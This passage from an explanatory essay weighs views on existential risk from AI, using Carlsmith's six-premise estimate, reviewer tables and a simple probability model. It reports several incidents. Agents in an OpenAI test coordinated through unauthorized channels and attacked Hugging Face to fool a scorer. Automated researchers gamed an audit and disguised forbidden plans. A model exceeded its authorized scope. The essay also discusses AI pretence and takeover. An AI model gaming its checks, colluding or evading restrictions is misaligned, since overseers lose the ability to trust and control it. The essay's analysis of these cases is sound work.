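Kraus doubts the comparison with evolution, and therefore the second premise, because AI companies watch over training, stop it now and then, try out awkward test cases and change course, which no engineer did for human evolution. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, adds that today's models learn from human writing and that their misbehaviour is usually familiar. For instance, chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps customers coming back (Collier, in *More Was Possible*, 2025).

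MIRI's best reply is that tests measure only behaviour, so a system can give the approved answers on an ethics test without having the values behind them. And if engineers reject every version whose reasoning looks dangerous, they may end up with one whose dangerous reasoning is harder to see. Good behaviour therefore doesn't prove good goals. But a system with the intended goals would pass the same tests, so the argument doesn't show that bad goals are likely.

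Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was also working at OpenAI, disputes the second premise differently in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He thinks an AI needs to follow a detailed specification, and do what ordinary people would consider reasonable where the specification is unclear, but doesn't need to love humanity. Engineers could then measure how often it complies and keep improving the rate. Commercial aviation has reached about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but that took decades, and Barak says AI companies won't have that long.

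Training would have to instil obedience too, so a supporter of the hard view can say that Barak has only replaced one goal with another. Barak admits that nobody yet knows how to make AI comply reliably. His hope rests on his stated assumption that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of present ones, so what engineers learn now will still apply.

Collier's main objection is to the last premise. She argues that humanity gets only one try if the first dangerous system is so unlike its predecessors that studying them was useless. That would take a sudden jump in ability, and the book contains little argument for one. Yudkowsky has replied that his case doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Kraus raises an objection similar to Collier's, seeing no reason to expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study and the first one too strong to stop. In the online supplement to their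 book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that expecting old methods to work on the new system is like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

Each side is right about a different kind of fault, because smooth progress in AI helps a great deal with ordinary faults but hardly at all with deliberate pretence. If AI improves smoothly, the first system strong enough to rebel will be almost the same as the one before it, so earlier tests will have shown whether it misunderstands instructions or cuts corners under pressure. They won't have shown whether it behaved well only because it expected to lose. Yudkowsky warned Christiano about the sudden change when such a system expects to win. Nobody yet knows how often training produces systems that pretend, which is what a newcomer should want to find out.

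Barak also rejects the idea that one failure must be fatal. He thinks the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs and might have ruled the world with them two centuries ago, but today it is poor and isolated. One hostile superintelligence among many obedient ones might be contained too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the others wouldn't be obedient, and that the machines might cooperate with one another against people. That reply assumes the second premise, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that premise.

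### Five hundred podcasts

These disputes are mostly about how training works and whether people can recover from its failures, rather than about what people want. Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong reached a similar conclusion about a much larger group in *Why They Disagree* (first circulated in December 2025, revised in September 2026). They used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, in which researchers, executives and writers discuss AI and other subjects.

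For each guest, two models separately extracted every conclusion about AI risk and its premises, including unstated ones, and a third model combined the results. The models sorted the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims, and value judgements. They then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as real contradictions. For those pairs, they looked for the *root* disagreements, the ones that would remain if all the others were settled.

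| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Judgements of value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two columns differ because people disagreed about some kinds of premise more often than others. Facts make up more than a third of what the guests said but less than a fifth of what they disagreed about. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe today's technology in much the same way. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable.

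Koçak and her colleagues summarize the two sides as *design* and *emergence*. Optimists tend to see AI as a product that people design, which therefore lacks the drives evolution gave animals. Pessimists see a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what its makers can foresee. This is close to the book's first premise, and to the split between tool and agent that Field found in his survey.

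The small share of value disagreements is partly due to the topic, since few people would defend extinction on a podcast. The guests could still differ about how much risk is worth taking for a cure for cancer. The method can detect value disagreements, which made up about a third of the total when the same models analysed arguments about AI companions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this tested whether the models had summarized the guests fairly, not whether they had found the right disagreements.

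Disagreements about causes and forecasts ought to respond to evidence, and 2026 produced plenty.

### July: the attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked the software platform Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents' main purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Some spoiled their own chances of passing to get information for the others.

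MIRI had argued that training for difficult tasks would produce systems that treat human restrictions as obstacles to get around, so the attack fits the hard view well. The cooperation fits too. More than 90% of the agents using the message board during the main part of the attack joined in, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that AI systems will keep one another in check. (They were mostly copies of one model, and nobody had told them to act as guards.)

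On the engineering view, this was a serious but ordinary failure. Barak had written eighteen months earlier that agents didn't yet follow their instructions reliably. OpenAI had set impossible tasks and used barriers that leaked, and it can fix both. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a shorter summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that the investigators could follow the agents' motives by reading their reasoning. But he also notes that, by OpenAI's account, its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. That is discouraging for Barak, who thinks detection matters even more than prevention.

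Neither MIRI's essay nor Barak's gave a probability for an event like this, so the likelihood ratio has to be a guess. The hard view shouldn't get too much credit, because even Ajeya Cotra, an investigator who has worried about AI for years, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected a few separate break-outs by agents trying to steal the answers. If a coordinated attack on this scale in 2026 had a 30% chance on the hard view and 15% on the engineering view, the ratio is 2. If the chance that the agents would rarely try to deceive people, given such an attack, was 60% on the hard view and 80% on the engineering view, the ratio is 0.75. The combined ratio is then 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 in favour of the hard view.

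### August: AI that repairs AI

Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism may be that AI could speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good solutions from its bad ones. Barak expects AI to make safety researchers much more productive, but he doesn't expect an "AI scientist" to solve alignment, because he thinks safety needs many layers of protection rather than one brilliant idea.

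Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of this at Anthropic. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to trick them into helping with something harmful. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and trying training methods, and sharing their results. A separate program scored the trained models, and the agents never saw the test questions.

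Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. The methods also helped on a test the agents hadn't been told about, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods too, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven faults the researchers tackled. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150.

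In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap. The version Anthropic released, which had gone through full alignment training, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 chose its best candidate using the same automated audit that produced the final score, so the 65% may be too high.

Someone with the engineering view can see this as the start of the repair loop they hoped for. A supporter of the hard view can answer that behaviour a test can measure is easy to improve, and that MIRI has always said training changes the surface. On this view, the dangerous mistakes would come in research that nobody knows how to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) had warned that automated research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI noticed, leaving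 a company falsely confident. Chen and colleagues cite this warning and accept that their results may not extend to such research.

The cheating could support either view. A monitor caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent merely resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so the reviewer wouldn't recognize it.

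The result was therefore fairly likely on both views, perhaps 65% on the hard view and 85% on the engineering view. The ratio of 65/85 = 0.76 slightly favours the engineering view. The ratio would have been much lower for a method that worked on faults nobody had measured.

### September: the model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

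The failed tests suit the hard view, since this was the company's newest model and it still had the fault that Barak described in early 2025. But on the engineering view this is what tests are for. The decision also counts a little against the book's picture of how people behave. In its story of an AI takeover, as Kraus points out, the company does no real safety testing and nobody else notices much either. (OpenAI had just been through a very public failure, and it may have been more cautious than it would be in an ordinary year.)

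Suppose such a failure had a 70% chance under the hard view and 60% under the engineering view, and the chances of OpenAI then holding the model back were 40% and 50%. The likelihood ratio would be (70/60) × (40/50) = 0.93, which is so close to 1 that it would barely change the odds between the two views. The hard view is mainly about models that pass their tests and are dangerous anyway, so a model that fails its tests provides little evidence about it.

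Multiplying the three ratios gives 1.5 × 0.76 × 0.93 = 1.06, so someone who began the year thinking the two views equally likely should end it at about 51% for the hard view. The ratios are guesses, and a reader who gives the July attack a ratio of 3 would end at 68%. The events also overlap, because two involve the same company. Even so, these three stories don't justify moving from doubt to near certainty in either direction.

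### Views that fit everything

It is suspiciously easy to interpret each event as support for either view. Collier complains that the book's thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence". The book says AI will have alien goals because companies grow it rather than write it by hand. But she notes that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AI by hand, and he reached the same conclusion by a different argument. Supporters of the engineering view can likewise treat a model's misbehavior as a fault found in time and its good behavior as evidence that engineers' methods work.

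A test can't support the same view whichever way it turns out. Suppose that, on the engineering view, a new model has a 40% chance of misbehaving badly in tests. A supporter of the hard view doubles her odds on that view if the model misbehaves, because she predicted trouble, and multiplies them by 1.2 if it doesn't, because she thinks it must be hiding something. A likelihood ratio of 2 means that the hard view gave misbehaviour a probability of 2 × 40% = 80%. A ratio of 1.2 means that it gave good behaviour a probability of 1.2 × 60% = 72%. These two probabilities must add up to 100%, but hers add up to 152%.

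If she thought misbehaviour was 80% likely, good behaviour had only a 20% chance, and seeing it should cut her odds to 20/60, or a third, of what they were. If she thinks a dangerous model would behave well as often as a safe one, her position is consistent, but then she can't count bad behaviour as support either, because she would expect it equally often from both.

### Three predictions for 2027

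The remedy is to write the probabilities down before the result arrives, when it is still hard to give both outcomes a high number. Marta, the civil servant, can do this for both views on her sheet, ideally after asking someone who holds each one. Predicting another incident wouldn't help her choose between the views, because both would make one nearly certain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has already documented 44 cases of AI agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results.

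These three would tell her more. The probabilities are invented, and a ratio above 1 favours the hard view.

| By the end of 2027 | Hard view | Engineering view | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company or outside investigator reports that agents ran an unauthorized copy of an AI inside the company for 30 days before anyone found it | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 |
| Small models repaired by Chen and colleagues' method keep at least half their improvement after long training on other tasks | 40% | 75% | 0.53 | 2.4 |
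| Automated researchers remove a fault that an outside team planted in a model, without being told what it was | 15% | 40% | 0.38 | 1.4 |

The table's first line comes from Cotra, who wrote at the end of August that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation of this kind within six months. She was forecasting what agents could do, but the table covers whether they are caught doing it, because only that can be checked. Anyone who would object in 2028 that the agents did it and nobody noticed should lower the 30% now, since they think discovery is unlikely even if their view is right.

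Chen and colleagues say they didn't test whether their repairs survive long training on other tasks, so a fairly modest follow-up could settle the second line. That line would also be the most informative if the answer is no. The third is closer to the real dispute because it removes the ready-made test that the agents could practise on. If nobody runs the last two experiments, Marta should cancel those predictions rather than count them as failures.

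### Can weak systems tell us about strong ones?

A supporter of the hard view could dismiss the whole table because all three predictions concern systems that people can still switch off, and the argument is about one they can't. On this objection, even a hundred successful repairs would not show that people could align a system they can't switch off.

If present successes don't count for much, present failures can't either. Yet MIRI's essay uses failures as evidence, citing an experimental model that hid secret instructions from its testers and Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which became notorious in 2023 for its hostile outbursts. Collier similarly points out that the book relies on the progress of today's AI to show that superintelligence is coming, then denies that studying today's AI can help. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that failure is stronger evidence than success. A method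 that can't control a weak system almost certainly won't control a strong one, while a method that controls a weak system might or might not work later. Barak agrees with the first half of this, doubting that any approach that shows no sign of working on current models will work on future ones.

Researchers can also test whether lessons carry over to stronger models by developing a repair on one model, applying it unchanged to models 5, 50 and 500 times as capable, and seeing whether its effect fades. They can put a model in a situation where it seems able to misbehave without being caught, though a more capable model is more likely to recognize the test. Steady results across several generations of models would be real evidence for the engineering view, but they couldn't rule out a system that waits to misbehave until it can succeed.

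Marta can allow for this by recording two probabilities: that today's methods work on systems people can still stop, and that methods which pass that test keep working once people can no longer stop the systems. If she puts the second at 60%, even perfect results in 2027 can't raise her confidence in those methods above 60%, unless the results also give her a reason to raise the second estimate.

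## Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate and a model built the same way

Marta's two probabilities about alignment form a short chain, so she can multiply them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, did the same for the whole argument that AI will take power from humanity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

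### Six premises

The premises concern what he calls *APS systems*. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion (advanced capability). It also makes and carries out plans (agentic planning) and understands what gaining power over people would allow it to do (strategic awareness).

| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
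|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
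| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He can multiply the figures because each one is conditional on the steps before it. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second if the first has happened, or P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). The same rule extends to six steps.

Carlsmith gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialized programs might do most work without any of them planning. On the third premise, he expects a perfectly aligned system to be very hard to build, because training rewards behaviour rather than goals. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it will meet, with limits and monitoring in place, and ordinary testing should expose many bad systems before release.

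A trillion dollars is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Carlsmith thinks smaller failures would probably come first, so the fourth premise requires people to have responded badly to them. Even then they might recover, so he gives the fifth premise only 40%. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to use less nuclear power, and a frightening AI failure might lead to bans that seem impossible today. His 95% for the last premise allows a small chance that the AI systems in charge would create a good future. He accepts that humans need not always hold power, but thinks any sharing of it should be by their choice.

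In May 2022 he added a note raising his total to more than 10%, without new figures for the premises. Shorter timelines alone can't explain the change, because even if the first premise were certain, the product would be only 7.9%, plus the one or two points he allows for catastrophes that don't fit the premises. A change to the fifth premise is a more likely explanation. Replying to Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he said he had been thinking of revising it, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage might be closer to losing control altogether than he had assumed.

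Carlsmith doesn't put much trust in the total. It ranges from about 1% to about 40% when he uses low or high figures for the premises. His central estimate also moves between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what considerations he has in mind. He warns that the people he talks to most about AI are friends and colleagues who are unusually worried about it.

### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy sought reviews of the report and published twelve of them. It explained in its form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that it wanted only rough probabilities for loosely defined claims, since even those are clearer than words such as "plausible". In 2023 it also paid Good Judgment to put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters.

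The table gives their answers as percentages, leaving out an anonymous computer scientist who didn't answer every question. Soares's figures for the six premises are quick guesses that multiply to 69%, but his overall figure comes from a version with three premises.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Major damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
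| Nate Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| *Carlsmith, 2021* | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
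| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Among the individual reviewers, the third premise best separates the worried from the unworried. All five who put the overall risk at 9% or more gave this premise at least 65%, and five of the other six gave it 50% or less. The product of Kokotajlo's six probabilities is about 108 times Garfinkel's. The third premise accounts for a factor of 5, the fifth for 3.2, the first for 2.6, and the remaining three together for 2.6. If the two discussed only one question, it should probably be whether engineers can easily train AI not to seek power, which Garfinkel thought they might be able to do.

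The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on each of the first three premises, but much more optimistic that people would prevent major damage and stay in control. Proof that alignment is hard would therefore hardly change their estimate. This fits the 2023 debates, in which sceptics cared more about lethal technologies than about alignment research. Carlsmith moved only somewhat in their direction. He wrote that their reasons hadn't persuaded him much, and that he had already allowed for the many thoughtful people who worry less than he does.

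Thorstad's estimate is about one in 4.5 million. His figures for the third and fifth premises alone lower it by a factor of 32,000 relative to Carlsmith's. He wanted a stronger argument for instrumental convergence, and in *What power seeking theorems do not show* he raises five challenges to the mathematical theorems some people use to support it. But a weak argument for a claim isn't strong evidence against it, and a probability of 0.1% is a very confident denial.

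Disagreements are even harder to see when the overall estimates match. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both say 2%. Wallace thinks APS systems probably won't be feasible by 2070 but expects serious trouble if they are, while the engineer thinks they almost certainly will be feasible and that people will avoid major damage. If both learned tomorrow that APS systems were feasible, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%. A newcomer who knew only their p(doom) would expect the news to change both estimates equally.

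### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

Yudkowsky thinks arguments like Carlsmith's often go wrong in three ways, and calls the result the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his list. People estimate the probability of later steps without really supposing that the earlier ones have happened. They forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to give each step a middling probability, so adding steps can make an event look unlikely.

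A forecast about Donald Trump shows the first mistake. As van Gelder (2016) recounts in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, the statistician Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he had to get through six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won it. (One success doesn't refute a forecast of 2%, but the method had a flaw.)

Suppose a candidate must get through six stages to win a race. There is a 10% chance that he is a strong campaigner, with a 90% chance of getting through each stage, and a 90% chance that he is an ordinary one, with a 45% chance at each. Before the race, his chance of getting through any particular stage is 49.5%, and multiplying that figure across all six stages gives 1.5%. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong, so his chance at the sixth is 80%. The correct probability of surviving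 all six is 6.1%, about four times as high.

Soares thinks AI risk has hidden causes like this too. If AI gets through the first few steps towards disaster, the world probably has some feature, such as sudden jumps in AI ability or incompetent governments, that also makes the later steps more likely. He particularly doubts that AI would do a trillion dollars of damage without going on to end humanity, since an AI capable of the first would soon be capable of the second.

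Carlsmith replies that the remedy is to make the hidden cause a premise. A forecaster who thinks Trump might be an unusually good campaigner should estimate the chance that he is, then estimate his prospects in either case. Some events do require several things to go right or wrong. The chance that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, is tiny however few steps the prediction is divided into. It is therefore useful to ask whether the steps in a chain are really separate. Carlsmith thinks that how hard alignment is and how soon AI arrives are mostly separate.

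The evidence that middling probabilities distorted Carlsmith's answer is mixed. Soares points out that six steps of 50% give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, so an author trying to sound reasonable will end up in that range whatever the facts are. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is less reassuring than it would otherwise be, because he was deliberately keeping his figures consistent. Soares's own answer fell only from 77% with three steps to 69% with six, but he was on guard against the effect. The choice of six steps is also arbitrary. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides much the same argument differently. It adds a premise that AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, and separates having the wrong goals from seeking power to achieve them.

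Guessing the total directly has its own bias. Van Gelder notes that people allegedly fail to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events. A burglar who must pick ten unrelated locks, with a 90% chance of picking each, sounds likely to get in, but his chance is only 35%. Kaufman adds that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of people who pass each stage, and do much better than by guessing the final figure. He concedes that it is hard to imagine a surprising event thoroughly enough to update on it, so he takes estimates made this way less seriously. Businesses also have an advantage over people estimating AI risk, since a shop can check its estimates every week.

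Breaking the problem into parts can also push the estimated risk up. Someone who lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each only a 10% chance gets a 65% chance of disaster overall. Soares suggests comparing a chain of things that must go wrong with a chain of things that must go right. He says humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research community to survive. If those have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of having all three is 22.5%.

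Carlsmith found this helpful but objected that humanity might survive without all three. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving with at least one missing, its overall chance of survival would be 22.5% + 0.3 × 77.5%, or about 46%. Both models therefore need an estimate of what happens when one of their conditions fails.

### Routes outside the premises

Carlsmith describes the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, because disaster could happen even if one of the premises were false. A company might release a dangerous system by accident or build one out of scientific curiosity. He doubts that such cases make up most of the danger.

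Some reviewers allowed more than Carlsmith did for scenarios outside his six premises. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. Lifland's 30% rises to 35–40% when he includes every kind of existential catastrophe involving AI. That higher figure covers more than Carlsmith's estimate, which leaves out cases such as a dictator using an obedient AI to seize the world. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* warns that a narrow definition can make a risk look small by moving some of the danger into another category.

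The superforecasters' median figures for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median overall answer was 1%. Each figure is a separate median, so perhaps no single forecaster held the combination of views in that row of the table.

### When each step is a range

Carlsmith gave each premise a single probability, though he was unsure of all of them. Suppose a reader thinks further study would lead her to assign each of six premises either 30% or 90%, with equal chances. Today she should assign each the average, 60%, and multiplying the six together gives 4.7%.

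Replacing the averages with the full ranges doesn't change this 4.7%, as long as learning about one premise wouldn't change her estimates of the others. But it does show how lopsided the possibilities are. There is about a two-thirds chance that study would bring her total to 2% or less, because a few low figures are enough to make the product small. There is a 1 in 64 chance that all six figures would turn out high, which would make the total 53%.

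For a bet or a decision today, the right figure is the average, even if the risk is "probably below 2%". A homeowner's most likely loss from fire this year is nothing, but an insurer who charged for the most likely loss would go bankrupt.

One analyst asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probabilities of steps like Carlsmith's, then combined answers drawn at random from different people 5,000 times. Half the results were below 3%. The analyst's headline risk was 1.6%, calculated as the geometric mean of odds, but the ordinary average of the same results was nearly 10%. Most of that difference came from the choice of average, which the earlier section on surveys discusses.

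Drawing the answers separately also ignores the correlation between each reviewer's answers. Ten of the reviewers in the table, not counting Carlsmith or the superforecasters, answered all six questions. Averaging their answers to each question and multiplying the averages gives 7.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's own answers and then averaging the ten products gives 17%. The second figure is higher because reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about the rest. In the example with 30% and 90%, if the six probabilities were always all high or all low, the overall risk would be 27% rather than 4.7%.

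### A model with three questions

A newcomer can build a smaller model than Carlsmith's that includes several routes to disaster from the start. The model below covers timelines, alignment and takeoff. Its inputs are all illustrative, for readers to replace with their own.

Timelines are *short* if AI can do nearly all AI research before the end of 2031. Alignment is *unsolved in time* if nobody has a reliable way to control much more capable systems when that AI arrives. Takeoff is *fast* if superintelligence follows within a year. The outcome being estimated is an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

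Give short timelines a probability of 1/3. Suppose alignment has a 60% chance of being unsolved if timelines are short and 30% if they are long. Its overall chance of being unsolved is then:

1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 30% = 40%

We can give a fast takeoff a 30% chance and assume for now that it is independent of the other two. That leaves four situations, each with its own chance of ending in catastrophe.

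| Situation | Chance of the situation | Chance of catastrophe in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved, fast | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% | 60% | 7.2% |
| Unsolved, gradual | 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% | 25% | 7.0% |
| Solved, fast | 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% | 8% | 1.4% |
| Solved, gradual | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% | 1% | 0.4% |

The contributions add up to 16%. The last two rows cover dangers that remain even if alignment is solved, such as a company that doesn't use the solution or a government that uses an obedient AI against its enemies. Almost half the risk comes from a gradual takeoff with alignment unsolved, which is easy to overlook because it is less dramatic than a sudden takeover.

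Suppose Marta had settled on a p(doom) of 5% before filling in these numbers. She can't consistently believe both, though the model doesn't prove that the 5% was wrong. To get back to 5% by changing only her view of alignment, she would have to lower the chance that it isn't solved in time from 40% to about 6%. Or she could keep the 40% and decide that unsolved alignment usually isn't fatal, cutting the table's 60% to 15% and its 25% to 5%. This position resembles the superforecasters'. If she finds neither change believable, her 5% was too low.

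### Choosing what to study next

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing one input at a time and seeing how much the answer changes. When the table below changes the chance that alignment is unsolved, it changes that chance for short and long timelines together.

| Input | Low case | Result | High case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines (1/3) | Certainly long | 13% | Certainly short | 23% |
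| Fast takeoff (30%) | 10% | 12% | 80% | 25% |
| Alignment unsolved in time (40%) | 10% | 6% | 80% | 29% |
| Catastrophe if unsolved and gradual (25%) | 10% | 12% | 50% | 23% |

Alignment changes the result by 23 percentage points, takeoff by 13 and timelines by 10. Someone who accepted these inputs and had been reading mostly about when AI will arrive should read about alignment instead. Even if she knew whether AI would arrive before 2032, her estimate would still be between 13% and 23%.

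How much each input moves the result depends partly on how far apart its low and high cases are. Raising each input by the same ten percentage points makes the comparison fair. The result then rises by 3.2 points for alignment, 2.8 for the chance of catastrophe if alignment is unsolved and takeoff is gradual, 1.8 for takeoff and 1.0 for timelines, so the 25% in the second row of the model deserves attention before takeoff speed. That chance depends on whether people would notice a dangerous system and stop it when they had years to do so. A civil servant may be better placed to judge this than an AI researcher.

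Marta should also consider how much she could learn about each question, because a month isn't worth spending on one that nobody can make progress on, even if a lot depends on the answer. If a month of reading about alignment would probably change that input by 5 points, her total would move by 1.6. If a month on takeoff would change its input by 15 points, her total would move by 2.7. She should therefore start with takeoff, even though the model is less sensitive to it.

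### Relaxing the independence assumption

The assumption that takeoff speed is independent of the other two questions is probably false. Christiano expects runaway progress to make alignment harder. If a fast takeoff has a 45% chance when alignment is unsolved and a 20% chance when it is solved, its overall chance is still 30%, but the risk rises from 16% to 18%. If every fast takeoff happened with alignment unsolved, the risk would reach 21%.

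Short timelines and fast takeoffs may also be correlated, because both are more likely if today's methods need only a little more work. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 50% chance if timelines are short and a 20% chance if they are long, and that takeoff and alignment are again independent once timelines are known. The total hardly changes, at 17%, but the estimate is now 27% if timelines are short and 11% if they are long, so learning about timelines matters 50% more than before. Assuming independence can therefore have little effect on the total but still give the wrong ranking of which questions to study.

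Marta can test this without statistics. For each pair of inputs, she can imagine learning the answer to one and ask whether she would change her estimate of the other. If she would, she should give the second input two values, one for each answer to the first, as the model already does for alignment.

### Allowing for a wrong model

Changing the inputs can't reveal that the three questions were the wrong ones. AI might never come close to doing nearly all research, or the danger might come from something nobody thought to include in the table. Carlsmith had a similar general doubt that detailed visions of the future tend to be wrong in ways their authors never considered.

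Marta can put a number on this doubt too. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that her model is badly wrong, in which case she would use her expert panel's estimate of 6%. Her total becomes 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 6% = 14%. If she thought a wrong model was more likely to mean that she had missed a serious danger, she might use 50% instead of 6%, and her total would be about 23%.

This allowance raises a tiny estimate enormously but barely changes a middling one. If Thorstad gave a 1% chance that his reasoning was mistaken, and put the risk at 5% in that case, his total would be about 0.05%, more than 2,000 times his stated figure. He could still regard the risk as small, but almost all of it would come from the possibility that he was wrong.

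### Keeping a dated record

When Marta changes an input, she should write down the date, the old and new figures, and her reason. The entries below are invented.

| Date | Change | Reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | First version | – | 16% |
| 10 March 2027 | Fast takeoff from 30% to 40% | A company reports that each doubling of its software efficiency takes less time | 18% |
| 2 June 2027 | Alignment unsolved from 60% and 30% to 50% and 25% | Repairs to small models survive long training on other tasks | 16% |

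Her total is back where it started, but she now thinks a fast takeoff is more likely and alignment is more tractable. A friend who saw only the two totals would think she had learned nothing in six months. Similarly, readers of Carlsmith's 2022 note know that his total at least roughly doubled, but not which premises he changed.

The record also means she doesn't have to rely on memory. If no company ever publishes the measurements behind the March entry, or an outside team finds an error in them, she can undo that change and keep the June one. And if her first ten changes are similar in size and nine of them raise the total, she has probably been giving each piece of bad news too little weight. In a well-judged estimate, changes of equal size should go up about as often as down, and nine or more rises out of ten would happen by luck only about 1% of the time.

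## Acting while the disagreement lasts

Marta's record may take years to become informative, and her ministry can't put off every decision until then. The people building AI can't put off every decision either. In July 2026, more than a thousand of them signed the same request, though they disagreed about how dangerous their work was.

### A request people could make for different reasons

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. AI companies think they may soon automate AI research, and progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. As Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*,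 the signers asked for tools to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary, but they didn't say that it already was.

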